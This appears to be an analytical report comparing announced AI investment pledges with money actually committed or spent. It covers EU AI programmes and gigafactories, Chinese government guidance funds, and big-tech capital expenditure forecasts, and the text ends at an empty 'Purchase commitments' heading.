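The European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) checked two promises from the EU's 2018 plan. The first was that public and private investment in AI across the EU would total €20 billion over 2018–2020 and then €20 billion a year for the next decade. The second was that the Commission would spend €1.5 billion of its own research money over the same three years, which it extended to €1 billion a year from 2021 to 2027.

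Total investment beat the target for 2018–2020, but the Commission had never specified how to measure the total or how much of it should come from governments and how much from companies. Only nine of the 20 national authorities that answered the auditors' survey had multi-year targets for public spending on AI. Companies were raising their AI spending anyway, and the investment gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The target was an accurate prediction, at least for those three years, but it is very hard to show that it caused any investment.

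The Commission's pledge of its own money is easier to check. It signed grants worth €1.4 billion against a target of €1.5 billion for 2018–2020. In 2021–2022 it signed €1.4 billion against a target of €2 billion, or 70 per cent. It fell short because the law setting up the new research programme was adopted only in April 2021 and the first work programme in June, so it signed very few AI grants that year.

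These ratios have three limitations. They count grants when they were signed, not when they were paid. The auditors had to identify AI projects by searching titles for terms such as "machine learning", so they will have missed some and included others that make little use of AI. The 2018–2020 total also includes €0.2 billion that went to countries outside the EU, and excluding it lowers the ratio for those years from 93 to about 80 per cent.

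Infrastructure did much worse than research. The 2018 plan called for €1.5 billion for sites where companies could test AI products in realistic conditions, such as hospitals and factories. By the time of the audit, the Commission had committed €111 million, about 7 per cent, to four sites. These opened in 2023 but still had to build their platforms, which would take more than a year. The Commission had published no calls for testing sites in finance, transport or security.

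The Digital Europe programme, which funds these sites, runs until 2027, so it's too early to call the remaining money lost. By June 2023, about 36 per cent of the way through the seven-year programme, the Commission had issued calls for 30 per cent of the programme's AI budget, only slightly behind an even pace. But calls come well before payments, and some of the recipients the Commission had already chosen were not yet operating.

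The European Innovation Council Fund, an EU fund that buys shares in young technology companies, had committed €259 million to AI companies by the end of 2023 but had paid out about €95 million. The auditors attributed part of the gap to the checks the fund makes before each investment. A reorganisation had also delayed the fund, which had invested only 2 per cent of its budgets for 2021 and 2022 by the end of 2022, and 14 per cent a year later.

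A smaller scheme for AI and blockchain companies paid out roughly on schedule. A €100 million EU guarantee was supposed to attract about €1.3 billion of investment over ten years, and companies had received €394 million, or 30 per cent of the total, within three years of the 2020 launch. Of the 20 companies the auditors examined, 60 per cent couldn't show any breakthrough AI innovation and about half were based outside the EU. In the spending formula, the share paid on time was therefore high, but the share that went to AI of the intended kind may have been under half.

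### Gigafactories: €30 billion announced, about €1 billion firm

In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, mostly from companies. It included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training advanced models. By the time the Commission opened a tender for them in July 2026, the gigafactory plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* attributes the increase in sites to strong interest in an earlier round.

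Of the €30 billion announced for the EU's AI gigafactories, €20 billion is private money that no investor has yet signed for. The other €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the firm EU commitment at around €1 billion, which the member states are expected to match. Any more EU money depends on the next seven-year budget, which starts in 2028. About 3 per cent of the announced total is therefore firm, or 7 per cent if the member states match the EU's commitment.

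Adding the €30 billion to the €200 billion would count the gigafactories twice, since they were part of InvestAI from the beginning. The enlarged plan also provides less money per site, about €4.3 billion on average, compared with €5 billion for each of about four sites in the €20 billion plan of 2025. The tender calls for at least 100,000 AI chips at each of three large sites and 75,000 at each of four medium ones.

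Public money will pay for computing time at the centres rather than directly for their construction. In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the agency that buys supercomputers for the EU, says that it and participating countries will buy this time from the winning consortia. Each consortium therefore has to raise most of the construction money itself, with the public contract as a promise of future income. Most public payments may well come after a site opens, so the EU's accounts could show very little spending for some years even if everything goes well. Building work and grid connections would be better signs of progress.

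Bids for the EU's AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. A week earlier, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists dates of 3 December 2026 and 4 February 2027. On 13 November, von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported. EuroHPC JU had not chosen any consortia by then.

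The main uncertainty is whether €10 billion of public money can attract €20 billion of private money. The auditors found that the EU's earlier AI research projects drew private co-financing at about the same rate as its other research projects. Research grants are a weak comparison, though, because a data centre can sell its computing time and a research project usually has nothing to sell. Companies showed enough interest in 2025 for the Commission to add sites, but an expression of interest commits a company to much less than a bid does.

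### A machine that did get built

EuroHPC JU, the agency running the gigafactory tender, has a good record with smaller machines that it funds itself. Its *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) reports that every supercomputer it operates is on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest. JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is in the top ten. It is Europe's first exascale computer, the class of machine that the UK cancelled. A second exascale computer, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027.

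JUPITER had advantages that the gigafactories lack. Public bodies agreed in advance who would pay, bought one machine for one site, and didn't need an investor to expect a profit. Its success shows that the agency can complete a large procurement, but it is very little evidence of whether private investors will provide €20 billion. Stan (2026) estimates in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre now running in the EU.

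### An election, and three plans with mostly private or unchecked money

The UK's exascale computer is the clearest case of an election stopping a programme. The new government cancelled it within a month of taking office, calling it an unfunded commitment. In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, where the cancelled machine would have gone. A total of British announcements since 2023 would therefore include roughly the same computer twice.

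France and Germany made the largest public AI pledges among EU members, according to the European Court of Auditors. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and another €1.5 billion for 2022–2025. Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and added €2 billion in 2020. These are planned sums, and the later pledges aren't evidence that either government had spent the first, since a government can enlarge a programme because it is going well or because it wants a new announcement.

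In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, about 36 times the two French strategies combined. The total is so much larger mainly because most of it is private or foreign money for data centres, including tens of billions from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian asset manager Brookfield. The French parliament doesn't vote on that money, so the state's accounts can't show how much of it is spent. The best substitutes are the investors' own accounts and evidence of building work at each site.

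### The results side by side

| Programme | Announced | Approved or committed | Paid | Date measured | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore over five years | ₹2,552 crore in the first two budgets | ₹276 crore | December 2025 | 11% of the two budgets, with three months left |
| EU research money, 2018–20 | €1.5bn | €1.4bn in signed grants | Signed grants as proxy | End of 2020 | 93% |
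| EU research and digital money, 2021–22 | €2bn | €1.4bn in signed grants | Signed grants as proxy | End of 2022 | 70% |
| EU testing sites | €1.5bn | €111m | Commitments as proxy | 2023 | 7% |
| EU AI and blockchain scheme | €1.3bn over ten years | €100m guarantee | €394m | End of 2022 | 30%, roughly on schedule |
| EU gigafactories | €30bn | About €1bn from the EU | No winners chosen | November 2026 | Too early |
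| JUPITER | One exascale computer | Bought with public money | Running machine as proxy | November 2026 | Delivered |

The ratios are not directly comparable because two are based on signed agreements, one on commitments and others on cash paid out. If every row were based on cash, the EU's research figures would be lower, at least until the projects finished.

How much of the pledged money is eventually lost depends on the cause of the shortfall. Late laws and slow tenders mostly postpone spending. The European Innovation Council Fund's spending rose from 2 to 14 per cent of its 2021–2022 budgets in a year, and Indian chip subsidies more than quadrupled once companies began meeting their targets. The money is lost if the finance ministry takes back what is unspent and doesn't return it, as may be happening to IndiaAI. Elections can also end a programme altogether.

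A shortage of projects or users ready for the money is harder to classify. Indian officials can't make researchers rent GPUs, and a longer deadline won't help if few organisations have work that needs GPUs. A lack of co-investors could also stop the gigafactories, but there will be no real evidence until the bids are in.

It seems reasonable to assume almost no first-year spending by a new programme that must run a tender before it can pay anyone, given IndiaAI's 3 per cent and the fund's 2 per cent. An established programme with recipients already in place will probably spend a much larger share, perhaps close to the 90 per cent typical of national budgets. A forecaster can usually tell which kind of programme a pledge funds on the day of the announcement, by checking whether the budget line already exists and was used to pay anyone the year before.

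## Chinese city and provincial funds: targets, money raised and money invested

Looking for an existing budget line works less well in China, because a city's budget covers only the city's own contribution to an AI fund. The rest of the published figure is a fundraising target. In 2018, Tianjin and Shanghai each announced an AI fund of 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion at the time. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) reports that Shanghai's fund began work in August 2019 with a tenth of its target.

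### How a guidance fund works

Guidance funds are commonly limited partnerships, a structure that venture capital firms use worldwide. Limited partners supply the money, and a general partner runs the fund and chooses companies to buy shares in, often only within one city or a few chosen industries. To attract outside investors, the government may offer to cover some of their losses. Most funds plan to spread their investments over as much as ten years, so they could easily spend nothing in the year they are announced.

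Some funds invest in other funds, which then raise more money from other investors. In January 2026 three Shanghai funds of this type chose 17 smaller funds to invest in, six of them for AI. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) gives the smaller funds' combined size as 22.89 billion yuan. The three Shanghai funds planned to provide 4.71 billion of that, so about four-fifths has to come from other sources.

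### How much the funds raised

Luong and colleagues reported that the funds had raised 43 per cent of their target by early 2020. The share of funds that reached their targets is lower. Wei and colleagues found that 480 of 1,849 funds (26 per cent) had done so by 2021, while more than 61 per cent were still raising money. Most of the others had closed or only just started. A fund that has raised 90 per cent of its target counts as a miss in this measure, though it has raised nearly all the money it sought. National funds are also typically several times larger than local ones, so if they raise money more easily, they increase the overall percentage of target money raised.

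The most recent figures are better. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports that by the end of 2024, investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan to 2,023 funds, or 62 per cent of the funds' combined target of 10.39 trillion. Some of the rise probably comes from the way of counting, since investors may not have paid in all the capital they committed.

Officials have also been closing failed funds. In 2021 Shenzhen ended 19 inactive sub-funds and took back the 5.72 billion yuan it had committed to them. Each closure removes an unmet target from the total, which raises the ratio even though nobody has paid in any more money. Between early 2020 and the end of 2024 the number of funds rose by 282 while their combined target fell by about 0.6 trillion yuan. (Wang's total leaves out infrastructure partnerships, which may explain part of the fall.)

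There is much less evidence on how much of their money the funds go on to invest. Wei and colleagues found that only 633 funds, or 34 per cent, had invested in a company or another fund by 2021. A few years earlier, China's National Audit Office checked 36 venture capital guidance funds in 11 provinces and found that six had never invested. The audit covered a small sample of one type of fund. Wei and colleagues used a database that relies on public records, and they acknowledge that it may miss some funds and investments. The true share of funds that had never invested is probably between a sixth and two-thirds.

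Some of the money the funds invested did not go into new technology. Auditors in Shandong reported in 2016 that nearly 2 billion yuan of guidance-fund capital had gone into loans, asset management products and the like. In Zhejiang, the manager of one county's sub-fund spent 91 million yuan on shares in companies already trading on an over-the-counter market. Luong and colleagues think tighter rules may since have made this less common.

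Private investors seem to have supplied little of the money. By Wei and colleagues' reading of a 2016 audit of 235 funds in 16 provinces, private capital made up 15 per cent of what the funds had raised. In four Shandong funds, the government and provincial state-owned companies together provided 81 per cent. The source of the money matters when a fund's size is used to measure how much private money the government has attracted, though not when forecasting total spending.

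### Why some funds fill up and others don't

In 2021 just over half of the funds that had made an investment were in China's eastern region, and a larger share of funds reached their targets in the eastern and central regions than in the west and north-east. An investment executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu could provide up to 70 per cent of a fund's target themselves, whereas some northern provinces might provide 10 per cent at most. A forecaster should therefore discount a northern province's announced target much more heavily than Zhejiang's.

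Wei and colleagues explain the shortfalls using data and interviews with five people in Beijing, so the causes are less certain than the totals. The executives they interviewed said that the best venture capital firms didn't need the money. Matrix Partners China, for example, managed more than 50 billion yuan, so a few million dollars from a local government made little difference to it. Local governments also normally told funds where or in which industries to invest, and expected private investors to put in two or three times as much as the government did. Weaker firms accepted these terms but were the least able to raise the private money.

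The share of funds reaching their targets had been falling since 2012, likely because local governments set up so many funds that they were competing for the same investors. In 2018 financial regulators made the problem worse by restricting the bank money that funds had relied on.

Many places also had too few companies worth investing in. One of the executives said almost every province has set up a biomedical fund, though only a few cities have a strong biomedical industry. Luong and colleagues cite a market research firm that found many regions had also started AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

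Local officials had stronger reasons to announce a large fund than to finish raising it. Most move to a new post after a few years, and their successors prefer to start their own funds. During President Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign, an official whose fund lost money could also face accusations of mismanaging state assets, which made it safer to announce a fund than to invest from it. Official evaluation rules from 2018 probably contributed to the problem. While a fund is investing, half of its score depends on "policy performance", which includes how much outside capital it attracts. Financial returns count only when the fund winds up, and then for a fifth of the score.

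Wei and colleagues' main example is Guizhou, a poor inland province. In 2016 its capital, Guiyang, and an insurance-industry investment fund set up China's first guidance fund for big data, hoping to attract 100–150 billion yuan. Wei and colleagues put the insurance fund's contribution at 20–30 billion yuan over the first two years, but their source dates from 2016, so this was probably a plan and not a payment. Chen Min'er, the provincial leader who had championed big data, moved to another post in July 2017. By 2021 Wei and colleagues could find no investment by the guidance fund.

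Yet Guizhou did get data centres. Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and Apple all chose to store data there, and the province offered cheap electricity, a mild climate and tax deductions. A prediction based on the fund's target would have been wrong about the money but partly right about the industry.

### The national chip fund

The central government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, in 2014 with a target of 120 billion yuan. Its first phase exceeded the target, raising 138.7 billion. A second phase in 2019 raised 204 billion, and a third in 2024 registered capital of 344 billion.

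State bodies held most of the Big Fund's first phase: the finance ministry had 26 per cent, the investment arm of a state development bank 23 per cent and the state tobacco company 14 per cent. According to a Chinese commentator whom Luong and colleagues quote, no private capital took part. Other public promises have also been most likely to be kept when the payer already had the money. The Big Fund didn't have to persuade private investors, so it is a poor model for a city that has to raise four-fifths of its target elsewhere. Wei and colleagues classify it as a guidance fund, but Acharya and Arnold don't.

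This fund took about five years to invest its money, and most guidance funds are slower. By the end of 2017, three and a half years after its launch, the fund had invested 81.8 billion yuan, or roughly 60 per cent of what it had raised.

### From $628 billion to $2–8 billion

Acharya and Arnold used the Big Fund's pace to estimate how much guidance funds actually invested in AI in 2018. They started with a list of major funds and picked 48 that appeared to focus on AI, emerging technology or other strategic technologies.

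| Step | Share applied | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Targets of the 48 funds | | $628 billion |
| Raised by late 2018 | At most a third | $209 billion |
| Invested during 2018 | A fifth | About $40 billion |
| Invested in AI | 5–20% | $2–8 billion |

The third comes from press reports on all guidance funds, and the fifth from the Big Fund. Acharya and Arnold estimated that Chinese government research programmes spent several per cent of their money on AI, then assumed that the share for guidance funds was about twice as high. The resulting estimate is between 0.3 and 1.3 per cent of the headline total, and far below the $70 billion that a US general had predicted for all Chinese AI spending in 2020.

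Several of these assumptions are generous. Funds announced only in mid-2018 are unlikely to have raised a third of their targets by the end of the year. Correcting this would change the estimate little, because these funds, in Tianjin and Shanghai and a smaller one in Beijing, made up only about 6 per cent of the $628 billion. The assumed pace of investment matters more. If funds spread their investments evenly over ten years, they would invest a tenth of their money each year, which would halve the estimate. The calculation also does not remove money counted twice when one fund on the list invests in another.

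The assumed AI share may have been too low. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund capital went to "AI-related" firms between 2000 and 2023. Applying that share to the $40 billion would give about $10 billion for 2018. But the label is broad, and the share may have been lower before the recent boom. AI-related firms can also spend the money on factories or salespeople. Acharya and Arnold stress that even their $2–8 billion is business investment, and that only a fraction of it would go to research.

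Only the first cut, from the $628 billion target to $209 billion, measures money the funds had not raised. The second reflects timing, since the funds could invest the rest in later years, and the third removes money that was never meant for AI. The funds therefore did not break 99 per cent of their promises. If the 48 funds raised nothing more and invested the whole $209 billion over five years, AI companies would get $10–42 billion, or 2–7 per cent of the target. That total is the better figure to compare with a multi-year target, while $2–8 billion is the better one to compare with another country's annual spending.

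### New rules and recent pledges

In January 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, tried to fix many of these problems. Under the *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), county governments need approval from a higher level to start a fund, and a government should not normally run two funds for the same industry. Finance departments should time their payments to match a fund's investments, so that money doesn't sit idle. Officials may no longer force state-owned companies to contribute or set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere. Managers' fees should generally depend on the capital investors have paid in or the amount invested, which removes one reason to want a large target.

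The effect on future realisation ratios is hard to predict. Smaller, better-planned funds should be easier to fill, but a city that can't lean on its state-owned companies may struggle to raise as much. The State Council also asked evaluators to tolerate normal investment losses, which might make officials more willing to invest. *政策组合拳落地，政府投资基金迈入高质量发展新阶段* (张 and 张) describes measures on where funds should invest, which other authorities issued in December 2025, and a State Council opinion on private investment funds from June 2026. It lists scattered investments and an emphasis on size over results among the faults the new rules might fix.

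The two main national funds since then overlap. Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) reports that the national AI fund registered with 60.06 billion yuan in January 2025, and TMTPost's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* reports that the third phase of the Big Fund supplied the full 60 billion. Adding the Big Fund's 344 billion to the AI fund's 60 billion therefore counts that 60 billion twice. The payment is also a transfer from one state fund to another, much like the Indian ministry's payments to its agencies, and AI companies get none of it until the AI fund invests.

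The other is a venture capital fund for several technologies, including AI. Nover's *China announces a state backed AI fund* reported that the original announcement was for $138 billion (about 1 trillion yuan) over 20 years, to come from local governments and private firms. The national fund itself has 100 billion yuan, which it passes to three regional funds that invest in smaller ones. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms get green* (2025) put the regional funds at more than 50 billion yuan each. Wang gives their registered size as roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each and counts more than 25 deals since their launch. By Wang's figures, the three together had 9 to 14 per cent of the 1 trillion yuan, which is not a sign of failure this early in a 20-year plan.

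City pledges have become smaller. 投中网's *LP周报丨220亿，今年最大地方国资基金落子北京* (2026) described a 22 billion yuan Beijing fund, which is not specifically for AI, as probably the largest local state fund of the year as of late June. In 2018, Tianjin and Shanghai each announced more than four times as much for AI alone.

Guangzhou announced a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026. Song (2026) reports in *Guangzhou Forms USD2.9 billion Fund* that a "small investment" from the city is meant to attract "large capital" from private investors. A Shanghai fund that invests alongside companies in AI began in July 2025 with 3 billion yuan (China Daily, *Nation's AI industry hailed as economic growth driver*, 2025). 姚 (2026) lists several smaller funds in a press round-up, *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*.

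| Fund | Headline | Evidence of money |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | Full amount transferred from the Big Fund |
| National venture capital fund | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Three regional funds registered; over 25 deals |
| 17 Shanghai sub-funds, six for AI | 22.89 billion yuan | 4.71 billion planned by the parent funds |
| Guangzhou AI fund | 20 billion yuan | A "small investment" promised by the city |
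| Shenzhen fund for AI, robotics and other technology | 2 billion yuan | 0.6 billion in a first phase |
| Hunan fund for measuring instruments | 1 billion yuan | 0.789 billion at first closing |
| Shenyang AI fund | 1 billion yuan | Only the total size reported |

The Shenzhen and Hunan funds are the most useful entries for a forecaster, because 姚 gives both a target and a first instalment. Shenzhen's fund began with 30 per cent of its target and Hunan's with 79 per cent, compared with a tenth for Shanghai's AI fund in 2019. Two small funds aren't enough to establish a trend, and the Hunan fund is unrelated to AI. Its backers included the provincial guidance fund, city funds and one manufacturer, so it probably raised money more easily than a fund looking for private investors would.

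### Strong firms from wasteful funds

Wang argues that the waste matters less than it seems, because China has built world-leading industries this way before. About 500 electric-car ventures started between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 of them later closed. The survivors became very good at cutting costs, and in 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars to Tesla's 1.64 million. Wang sees AI following a similar path. China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and competition between their developers helped cut the price of using them by more than 90 per cent. Luong and colleagues also warn against dismissing guidance funds, which they consider very likely better than older tools such as cash handouts to favoured companies.

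But it isn't clear how much of this success the funds caused. Wang attributes the electric-car boom to subsidies, tax breaks and easy production licences, so the boom is weak evidence for guidance funds in particular. DeepSeek's R1 model made it China's best-known AI developer in January 2025, but The Information reported that the company completed its first funding round only in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan. Guidance funds therefore can't have paid for R1 by buying shares in DeepSeek.

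Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, better supports Wang's argument. It was little known for several years after its founding in 2016. After the industry ministry named humanoid robots a priority in November 2023, Unitree quickly raised nearly 1 billion yuan from state-backed and private investors. But Wang also describes investors in the sector as making "safe bets", so some may have chosen a company that would have succeeded anyway. Guidance funds do seem to prefer established companies, since only about 6 per cent of their investments in 2018 were in companies at the earliest stage.

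A more persuasive argument is that private investors follow the government's lead, so a pledge can attract money that never passes through a guidance fund. Chinese start-ups building robots and other AI with a physical body raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, after the ministry made humanoid robots a priority. Investors were also excited about robots in countries without such a policy, so the announcement can explain only part of this funding.

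Companies' own fundraising is now a better guide to the scale of Chinese AI investment than the targets of state funds. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) reports that the city's AI sector raised more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, over 30 per cent of the national total. That implies a national total of around 300 billion yuan in six months, five times the size of the national AI fund.

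Money that companies and governments have spent may still add little capability. Wang reports that many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity since the 2023 boom, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

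## Company spending plans: forecasts to investors and promises to governments

The biggest American technology companies pay for most of their data centres themselves, so their plans don't depend on raising money for a fund. They announce two different kinds of figure, forecasts to investors and promises to governments. In January 2025 Meta told investors to expect capital expenditure of $60–65 billion that year. That September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told President Donald Trump at a White House dinner that Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028.

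Anyone can check the first figure within a year, because Meta reports its capex every quarter using the same definition, but no line in Meta's accounts corresponds to the second figure.

### The 2025 forecasts were too low

| Company | Forecast in early 2025 | Spent in 2025 | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $75bn | $91.4bn | 1.22 |
| Amazon | About $105bn | $128.3bn | 1.22 |
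| Meta | $60–65bn | $72.2bn | 1.16 |
| All three | About $243bn | $292bn | 1.20 |

Meta's ratio uses the midpoint of its range. Alphabet gave its figure on its *2024 Q4 Earnings Call*, and Fortune (2025) reported that servers would take the largest share. Amazon didn't name a total, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the $26.3 billion it spent in the last quarter of 2024 was a reasonable guide to its quarterly spending in 2025. That rate would come to about $105 billion for the year.

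Microsoft is harder to score because its financial year ends in June and it gave no forecast for calendar 2025. In January 2025 it said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. Its total capex that year was $88.2 billion, so the ratio of actual to planned spending was at most about 1.10, and lower if any of that capex went on other things. In the following quarter, Microsoft spent $34.9 billion after forecasting more than $30 billion, according to GeekWire.

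Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending forecasts during the year. By October, Alphabet expected to spend $91–93 billion and Meta $70–72 billion, and both forecasts were almost exactly right. Three-quarters of the year had already passed by then, so the forecasts from January or February are a better test of how well the companies predict their spending.

Low first forecasts are common outside technology too. The Australian Bureau of Statistics asks businesses about their investment plans every quarter and publishes seven estimates for each financial year, the first about four months before the year begins and the last after it ends. The first estimate is usually too low because businesses know about large building projects well in advance but decide on much of their equipment during the year. The Bureau also calculates realisation ratios, which divide actual spending by each earlier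 estimate, and analysts use the ratios from past years to scale up each new first estimate.

If Australian mines and shops also spend more than they first forecast, a ratio of 1.2 for Alphabet is weaker evidence of extraordinary demand for AI. Some of the extra spending probably comes from the way managers fill in a plan. But the survey pools thousands of businesses, so one company's cancelled factory offsets another's new one. A single company's forecast can be much further off, in either direction.

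### Meta's cuts in 2023

In October 2022 Meta forecast capex of $34–39 billion for 2023. Its revenue was falling, and its share price dropped by about a quarter the day after the forecast. Meta lowered the forecast to $30–33 billion in February 2023 and to $27–30 billion in July. It spent $28.1 billion, or 77% of the midpoint of its first forecast.

Meta attributed the February cut to its switch to a cheaper data-centre design, which required less construction that year. In July it cited savings on non-AI servers, as well as project and delivery delays that would push some spending into 2024. So part of the shortfall was a delay and part was a real cut. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also reduced its capex in 2023, which Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* describes as unprecedented. Both cuts came in the first year after the launch of ChatGPT, when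 interest in AI was rising very fast.

Microsoft had a shorter pause in late 2024. According to Platformonomics, the company slowed construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of data-centre capacity and told investors that capex growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later.

Companies can change course this quickly because they spend most of the money on equipment rather than buildings. About two-thirds of Microsoft's capex in the second quarter of 2026 was for short-lived assets, mainly processors. When an analyst asked that July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt, Amy Hood, its finance chief, replied that processors have fairly short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down" the largest part of the spending. Microsoft can also delay the buildings.

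Actual spending therefore ranged from 0.77 times the forecast made at or just before the start of the year, in a bad year for one company, to 1.22 times in a boom. A range of about a quarter either side of the forecast would have covered all of these cases, which is far narrower than the threefold range needed for a new government programme.

### 2026: higher forecasts and dearer parts

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the forecasts of the four largest spenders for the whole of 2026:

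| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (outside estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

The January total is a little misleading because it includes Fitzgerald's estimate for Microsoft, which had not published a forecast for the calendar year. The midpoint of the other three companies' combined forecasts rose 11 per cent, from $505 billion to $560 billion.

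In July, Microsoft (2026) lowered its forecast for 2026 investment to about $175 billion, from roughly $190 billion in April. The reduction resulted from an accounting rule about leases, not a change in plans, and the table shows only part of it. When a company rents a building for most of the building's useful life, the rule treats the deal, called a finance lease, much like a purchase, and the company adds the full value to its capex on the day the lease starts. An ordinary rental, called an operating lease, doesn't count as capex.

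Microsoft now assumes that its data centres last 25 years, up from 15. A 15-year lease therefore covers only 60 per cent of a building's assumed life instead of all of it, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which it does not count as capex. This will lower its reported capex by about $15 billion, even though it will occupy the same buildings and pay the same rent.

The October cut, from $175 billion to $170 billion, did reflect a change in what Microsoft would receive. Hood blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some contracts for GPU capacity slipped into the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expects its capex to grow faster then. The delays also affected quarterly spending. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for July to September and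 spent $45.2 billion, so the ratio of actual to forecast spending was at most 0.90. Weak demand doesn't seem to have been the problem, since Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026) quotes Hood as saying that demand still exceeded supply.

Microsoft could still end up buying less of the delayed capacity. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) summarises reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its specialist AI cloud suppliers and had not decided which to stop using. One of them, IREN, moved a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027, partly because a customer had revised its design. IREN didn't name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked it for a networking upgrade, so Microsoft may have caused some of the delay itself.

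The realisation ratio should be calculated as $170 billion divided by $175 billion, which is 0.97. Dividing by April's $190 billion gives 0.89, but that counts a bookkeeping change as a spending shortfall.

By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, about 70 per cent of their forecast total. They needed to spend another $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the $210 billion they spent in the third, so the total looks achievable. Alphabet's and Meta's individual forecasts look harder to meet. Alphabet needed to spend $63–73 billion after spending $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and Meta needed to spend $49–59 billion after spending $34.9 billion. If both repeated their third-quarter spending, Alphabet would finish the year at about $183 billion and Meta at about $121 billion. Both totals would fall short of the October forecasts but within the ranges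 the companies gave in January.

Amazon would have to spend only about $43 billion in the last quarter, after $78.7 billion in the third, for the four-company total to match the forecast. Part of this gap arises because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases, while Amazon's forecast covers only cash. Even so, Amazon seems more likely than Meta to overshoot its forecast.

Some of the extra spending covers higher prices rather than more hardware. Microsoft said that about $25 billion of its $190 billion forecast, or 13 per cent, came from higher component prices. Meta (2026) raised its forecast range by $10 billion in April, citing mainly higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, extra data-centre costs for future years.

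If components took the same 13 per cent of all four companies' spending, they would account for about $95 billion of the October total. The total has risen by about $85 billion since January, so higher prices could explain the entire increase. This is a rough upper estimate, because the January forecasts may already have allowed for some of the price rises, and companies with long-term supply contracts or their own chip designs may have paid less. Even so, forecasters estimating the companies' compute should not assume that a higher capex forecast means proportionally more chips.

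The companies are also less able to pay for their plans out of income than they were in 2025. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left from operations after capex, at $62 billion for the year to September 2026, down 70 per cent from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative in the latest quarter for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. All three can borrow easily for now, but their 2027 plans will depend more on lenders than their 2025 plans did, which is one reason to be cautious about applying the 2025 ratios. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Alphabet expects a significant increase, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

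### Two totals for the same year

Platformonomics counts $416 billion of capex by the four companies in 2025. A total of about $360 billion is also arithmetically correct if it includes only cash purchases of property and equipment and uses Microsoft's financial year to June.

Three choices make most of the difference:

| Choice | Effect on the $416bn total |
|---|---|
| Leave out Microsoft's finance leases | $29bn lower |
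| Use Microsoft's year to June 2025 and not the calendar year | About $30bn lower |
| Leave out Amazon's spending outside AWS | About $38bn lower |

The first two overlap, so the reductions can't simply be added together. An analyst who uses Microsoft's financial year and the other companies' calendar years is also comparing different periods, and the six-month gap matters a lot when spending is growing by more than half in a year.

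The best total depends on its use. An estimate of AI data-centre investment should include leases, since a leased server trains models as well as a purchased one. It should leave out Amazon's warehouses, trucks and satellites, which make up most of the $38 billion. Platformonomics says the most common mistake in counting Amazon's capex is assigning all of it to AWS.

Even when counted carefully, capex leaves out some spending on data centres that a company will use. Meta owns a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected combined cost of $41 billion. It has committed to pay a fifth of that cost and to rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors will pay the other $33 billion or so, which will not appear in Meta's capex.

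### Purchase commitments

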